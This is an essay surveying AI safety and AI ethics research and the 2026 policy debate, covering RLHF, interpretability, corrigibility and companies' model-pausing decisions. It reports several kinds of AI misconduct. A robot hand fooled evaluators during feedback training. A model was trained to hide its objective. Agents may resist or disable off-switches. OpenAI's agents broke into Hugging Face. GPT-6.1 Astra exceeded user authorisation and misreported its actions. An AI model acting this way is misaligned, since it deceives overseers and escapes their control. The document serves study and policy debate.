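| ETO | All AI research with English abstracts, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| LessWrong post | Three conferences, 2026 so far | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Selected generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

Growth in the number of papers is easier to interpret than the number itself. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so research on present harms grew about as fast as the conferences did, while safety research grew much faster. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics papers' share fell to 4.2%.

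The people writing safety papers have changed too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong count had a verified link to an organisation or funder dedicated to safety, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the movement that began the field. This suggests they found some of the field's problems worth studying, whatever they think of superintelligence.

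### Learning from human feedback

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to make this possible. According to Roytburg and Miller, it turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into five technical problems, including systems that cheat for reward and systems whose work is too complex for people to supervise. Researchers could study all five in the AI systems of the time.

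The most successful product of this approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the works raising the concern that a system's objectives might not match ours.

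The method has three steps. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, then learns to give each example a score *r* that predicts those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they actually choose it 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. The original system then practises whatever earns a high score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be very hard to define in code.

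OpenAI later applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, in much the same way. Developers now combine human feedback with feedback from other AI models and with automatic checks, but learning from people's preferences is still a standard part of making a chatbot.

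This work has helped with some present harms. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it was no better on tests of bias. Feedback can also create harms, because people reward answers they like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas.

The 2017 experiments had already produced a small example of a more serious weakness. Evaluators were teaching a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. Human feedback teaches a system to satisfy its evaluators. Satisfying them is nearly the same as doing the job well when they can see what is happening, but may be quite different when they can't. The method's success with chatbots is therefore good evidence that work inspired by superintelligence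 can be useful now, but much weaker evidence that the method would control a superintelligence.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Some of this research began with present concerns and was later extended to future ones. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that researchers were developing ways to explain the decisions of deep-learning systems long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" became popular. Some wanted to help people challenge a decision about a loan or a prison sentence. Those worried about superintelligence were interested because a system's internal workings might reveal that it was deceptive even if it behaved perfectly.

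In 2024 Anthropic researchers found millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to recognisable concepts. Some of the concepts were harmless, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Other patterns corresponded to deception, flattery and prejudice, so the same technique produced findings relevant to both concerns.

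A 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks is a clear example of one tool serving both concerns. They asked language models to screen job applicants and added realistic details, such as a description of the company. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Finding and cancelling the models' internal signals for race and sex usually reduced the difference to below 1%.

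In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested interpretability by training a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams also relied on the training data and clever questioning, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers gave less priority to a popular technique for finding concepts inside models after it did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

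By 2026 interpretability had become the largest branch of safety research at the main conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count and 761 of the 2,182 in Silva and Oduro's. Developers can use it to look for a problem they already suspect, such as a model detecting that it is being tested. They still can't use it to establish that a model has no harmful goal, which is what people who were worried about superintelligence wanted from it.

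### MIRI's mathematics of agents

From about 2014, MIRI instead worked on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, trust its successors and accept correction. The institute aimed to understand highly capable agents in general before anyone knew how to build one.

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, shows both the appeal and the difficulty. If an agent values finishing its task at 10 points and being switched off at 3, it will try to stop people pressing the off switch. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 15, the agent will try to press the switch itself. If they make the two values equal, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working and might disconnect it to save a little effort. Soares and colleagues examined several more sophisticated versions and found that none had all the properties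 they wanted.

That result is still relevant, since developers in 2026 still worry about agents that work around attempts to stop them. But the mathematics has had little influence on how companies build AI. Language models have no list of values that a designer can edit, and they improved before anyone had solved the problem for ideal agents. Agent foundations accounts for only 27 of the safety papers in the LessWrong count, although conferences were never its main outlet.

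MIRI itself became pessimistic. In 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's separate and mostly secret projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

MIRI said that agent foundations was moving too slowly compared with AI, not that the mathematics was wrong or the questions unimportant. A defender could add that AI systems which prove famous theorems might now speed up this work, but they would help most with proofs, and much of the difficulty is in finding the right definitions.

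The contrast with human feedback supports Ord's warning about nearsightedness. Christiano also had superintelligence in mind, but he could test his method on working systems and change it when it failed. MIRI's researchers had no such system to test their ideas on. Two programmes are too few to prove a rule, and the comparison favours work that was easy to sell, but it suggests that research on future AI does better when tests on present AI can show where it is wrong.

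### Did safety research make AI more capable?

The main criticism of training on human feedback is also that it is easy to sell. GPT-3 was often awkward to use, and OpenAI made it far more helpful with human feedback, using less than 2% of the computing power of the original training. ChatGPT's success then brought enormous investment into AI. Critics within the safety movement argue that some of its best-known research shortened the time left to solve the problem.

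Christiano answered the critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He still stood by his reasons for the work. He thought companies would have found other ways to make language models useful, and that holding back a simple method would mostly have delayed the gains until they came all at once. This is plausible but impossible to check, because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI did not do the research. But he conceded an important point to the critics, that not all progress with human feedback counts as progress on alignment.

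In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the related suspicion that developers relabel ordinary improvements as safety. They collected scores for 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the differences between the models' test scores. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

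| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervision | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
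| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing on the basis of stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability correlate with one another at about 67.5% on average, so the first four tests behave like additional tests of general ability. A company could train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

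It doesn't matter to users why a model becomes more truthful. But Ren and colleagues are asking where safety researchers should spend their time, and there is little point in spending it on something that companies will improve anyway.

A better reply comes from research on supervision, which tests whether people can answer difficult questions with an AI system's help when they don't already know the answers. These experiments are meant to measure how well the person does, not how well the model scores on the questions by itself. Ren and colleagues answer that existing evaluations don't separate the two, and that many methods developed for supervision have ended up only raising scores in mathematics and question answering. This is a strong criticism of the tests as companies have used them, but it doesn't show that better supervision is the same as greater ability.

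Ren and several of his colleagues work at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. They propose defining safety research as work on goals that general progress in AI does not achieve by itself. Most of the bias tests they tried meet that standard better than the tests of alignment with human preferences do. By their definition, people worried about superintelligence have no good reason to exclude bias from safety research. The results also give people worried about bias no reason to expect bigger models to fix it.

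### Where the programmes part

Some questions about present harms remain even if alignment succeeds completely, because an aligned system does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend something harmful. A government that wants to follow protesters through a city would find a surveillance system that never misunderstood an instruction very useful. Fewer mistakes would spare people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match, but would also make the surveillance more effective.

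Labour raises a similar problem. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for ChatGPT's filter took home less than $2 an hour. The filter made the product safer for its users, but alignment theory does not cover what the workers should have earned. Few ethics papers focus on such subjects either. Of the 4,226 that Silva and Oduro identified, 58 were mainly about labour and 27 about surveillance and policing.

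Safety measures can also cause the harms that ethics researchers study. Silva and Oduro cite work showing that filters for toxic language and some forms of alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English. A safety team that tests only whether its filter blocks insults will miss this harm. About 94% of safety papers rely on automatic measurements, compared with roughly 69% of ethics papers, and only about 1% study people, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers.

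Silva and Oduro also report that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, against 78% of ethics papers. That comparison is less fair, because their rules do not count a warning about catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people. The finding on methods is more useful. A shared programme would need researchers who interview people and study AI in use, and hiring more neural network experts would not provide them.

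The methods that expose present harms usually depend on knowing the right answer. Someone auditing facial recognition knows who is in each photograph, and someone auditing a lender can wait to see which borrowers repay. If an AI system designs a computer network that no human engineer fully understands, an auditor has no right answer to compare it with, and may learn of a hidden weakness only when the system exploits it. Consulting the people affected can show what they want from the system, but not whether the system has adopted those aims or merely behaves as if it had.

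Much of the safety research at conferences does not address this problem either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count are mainly about controlling untrusted systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. In the LessWrong count, which uses different categories and includes 2026, the figure is 101 of 2,328. More of this work appears in company reports and online, but at the conferences the two camps share, most safety papers are about making models easier to understand, harder to attack or better at following instructions.

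OpenAI dealt with the robot hand that had misled its evaluators by adding thick white lines to the picture so that they could judge depth. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems smarter than their overseers, aims to find a comparable aid for judging work that people cannot follow at all. Even an excellent audit for bias does not provide one.

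## What does each view recommend doing now?

People who fear superintelligence and people who fear biased hiring software can support the same interpretability research but want very different laws. In late 2026, five programmes were competing for governments' attention. They partly overlap, and many people support more than one.

| Programme | Researchers should | Companies should | Governments should |
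|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | Give up work that leads towards it | Stop trying to build it | Agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it |
| Slow down | Find ways to measure and control the pace | Let outside evaluators in, and delay using new models for AI research | Require tests and block dangerous models |
| Build resilience | Reduce uncertainty about AI's effects | Report incidents | Strengthen society's defences and protect competition |
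| Put present harms first | Audit systems already in use | Repair or withdraw harmful products | Enforce people's rights |
| Keep building quickly | Carry on | Pay for harm their products cause | Avoid licences and approvals |

### A ban on superintelligence

MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, and calls for an aggressive response from governments. In November 2025 some of its researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. The second limit helps enforce the first, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice runs at perhaps 40% of that. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as many operations as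 the treaty would allow.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for less. Its signers want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. Someone who believes that superintelligence is possible and that nobody yet knows how to control it can support the statement without sharing MIRI's near-certainty about extinction. The Future of Life Institute lists extinction last among its concerns, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

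If superintelligence is impossible, the Statement's ban would do little harm, because nobody could have broken it. MIRI's treaty would have large downsides, because it would also stop companies from training new models like the ones they already sell, and would leave governments with a worldwide system for monitoring computers. But a ban on superintelligence alone is hard to enforce, since nobody can predict which training run will produce it, whereas inspectors can at least estimate how many operations a run uses.

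### Slowing down

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the proposal, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that preparation has to come before an emergency, because companies and governments that wait for one may be unable to coordinate.

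By November, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to begin pacing frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He outlines a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run if it judged the risk unacceptable.

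Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement most when it was fastest. If a generation of models takes a year to develop, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter, but if AI has cut development to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long.

Lifland (2026) models the effect of this wait in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. If the wait applied to every improved model from January 2027, Lifland estimates it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

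Amodei bases his programme on the belief that a modest delay, used well, can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. If he is right, Amodei's law would postpone a disaster by months. If superintelligence is not dangerous at all, the law would delay progress by a few months and create a lot of paperwork.

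A company that believes in the danger could slow down without a law, but a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, explains why it might not. Suppose a company sees an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It would then believe that stopping alone doubles the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%, so it asks for a rule that slows everyone. The reasoning is coherent, but every company can use it, and they can't all be safer than their rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

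Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Unlike most arguments for slowing down, this one doesn't depend on alignment failing, because Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. But the limits would evolve, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are none. That is a little harsh, since a moving limit can still cause delay, but the proposal means little until someone specifies who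 may change the limits.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change economies over decades and people to stay in control of it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. For example, they want software developers to use AI to find flaws in their programs before attackers do. They also want companies to report harmful incidents, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI systems. Finally, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, so that later policies are based on better evidence.

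Narayanan and Kapoor prefer competition, openly available models and more than one regulator, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If they worked, a few companies would gain a great deal of power, and a fault in one widely used model could affect everyone who depended on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic policies meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their own policies carry the opposite risk. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and defences designed against human attackers might not stop a system that plans better than the defenders. To allow for error, they advise governments to be ready to change course, but this helps only if the evidence arrives early enough.

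### Present harms first

People who put present harms first usually want rules about particular uses of AI. New York City, for instance, has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Such laws need enforcement. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found that only 18 had posted an audit, partly because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them.

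Some demands concern what companies agree to sell. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

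Critics in this camp also ask who should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that competition. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects both Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

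People can support protections against wrongful arrest or unfair hiring whatever they believe about superintelligence, but putting those harms first assumes that superintelligence is impossible, distant or unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that assumption is wrong, a government could have excellent rules for hiring software and no power over a dangerous training run. It would still have experienced auditors and regulators, who take years to train.

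### Building quickly

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down on their own if they are so worried. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay when their products injure people.

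Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his objection that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, while firms that make small custom models can't. For example, a $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of yearly revenue for a laboratory earning $50 billion, but half of it for a start-up earning $10 million. A law that covered only the most expensive models would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss some danger, because people can download small models, customise them and remove their safeguards.

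Sacks holds his position because he believes that the alarm is exaggerated and that customers and courts already discipline AI companies. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks even suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

If Sacks is wrong about the danger, liability is a poor substitute for prevention. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, an accident that killed ten million people would do about $130 trillion of harm, roughly the whole world's yearly output. No company could pay that much, and no lawsuit would be possible after an extinction. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

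A better argument for speed is that people will die during a delay whom advanced AI could have saved. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, getting it two months later would mean about a million more deaths. That is about one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so counting only them, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.013 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the delay would have to reduce it by about 1/400. If the risk is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, the delay would have to reduce it by about 1/30. Someone who wants to build quickly therefore has to argue that the risk is very small, or that two months would do almost nothing to reduce it. The second argument is quite plausible if companies spend the two months making AI more capable.

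### Williams on sceptics and preparation

Williams (2026), who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that even sceptics should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously when deciding what to do. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction specifies a direction of change, its speed and its scale.

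Williams says the best sceptical arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual. They don't show that AI is developing in a different direction. He knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so a responsible sceptic has to accept that the other side might be right.

This is a strong argument for measures that take a long time to build and do little harm if nobody needs them. If a century of technological progress took forty years instead of ten, governments would still need laws that could deal with AI and people who understood it. The argument for a halt is much weaker, because the case for one depends heavily on speed. Williams's three predictions also leave out what the systems would try to do. Someone could accept all three and still agree with Pinker that machines have no reason to seek power.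 That person would have reason to prepare for lost jobs and concentrated wealth, but less reason to prepare for an AI takeover.

### Decisions companies have already made

In 2026 AI companies held back models for both present and future reasons.

| Decision | Stated reason | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Present |
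| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Present |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January | It wanted better alignment and security first | Future |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in capabilities research | It wanted to take a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement | Future |

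EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the pause after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added a second reason for caution by reporting early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That risk came from a model OpenAI already had but had not released.

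OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that the two tests concerned whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI's stated reason for the delay was the conduct of an existing model. Writers on superintelligence worry about the same conduct, but a company could have shelved the model on these results without believing in superintelligence.

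Anthropic delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably small because research continues in the meantime, so the model starts late but benefits from six more weeks of discoveries. The 14-day wait is shorter but applies to each new model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept applying it while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about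 two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These estimates measure lost speed, whereas Anthropic said it wanted time to make the model safer. If the extra work prevented theft of the weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Outsiders can't easily check this. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the time on other kinds of training anyway, as part of its normal cycle.

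### Shared measures and real conflicts

Outside testing has the widest support. Amodei wants to make it compulsory, Lifland agrees, and people concerned with present harms have demanded independent audits for years. According to Amodei, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also encourages evaluators inside companies. Supporters would test for different things, but one law could require checks for both sabotage and discrimination. They disagree more about who should test models and what should happen when a model fails. Sacks has questioned METR's independence and opposes giving regulators the power of approval that Amodei thinks necessary.

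Incident reporting should be easier to agree on, because it is useful whether AI is a normal technology or a step towards superintelligence. A report of an agent breaking into another company helps that company's customers now and gives researchers evidence about more capable systems. Whistleblower protection and better security against theft have similar advantages. MIRI could accept all of these measures and still think them far too weak.

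The camps disagree much more about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a defence against concentrated power, but people who fear what the next model could do worry that nobody can reverse its release. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from the signers of an industry letter in the summer of 2026. The company replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but warned about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Even without a ban, a government able to block dangerous releases would probably block open ones first, because a company can withdraw or repair a model that runs only on its own computers.

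Limits on training are even harder to agree on. People who want a ban think testing a superintelligence after it is built would be too late, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the controls needed to prevent superintelligence would create the concentration of power they fear. Supporters of slowing down also disagree with each other. Amodei would block models that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Lifland expects constant arguments over whether a model met those conditions, because the science of risk assessment is poor. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

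Governments may not choose between these recommendations until something goes wrong. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. If the experts are right, incident reporting will also help legislators understand what happened when they respond to an accident.
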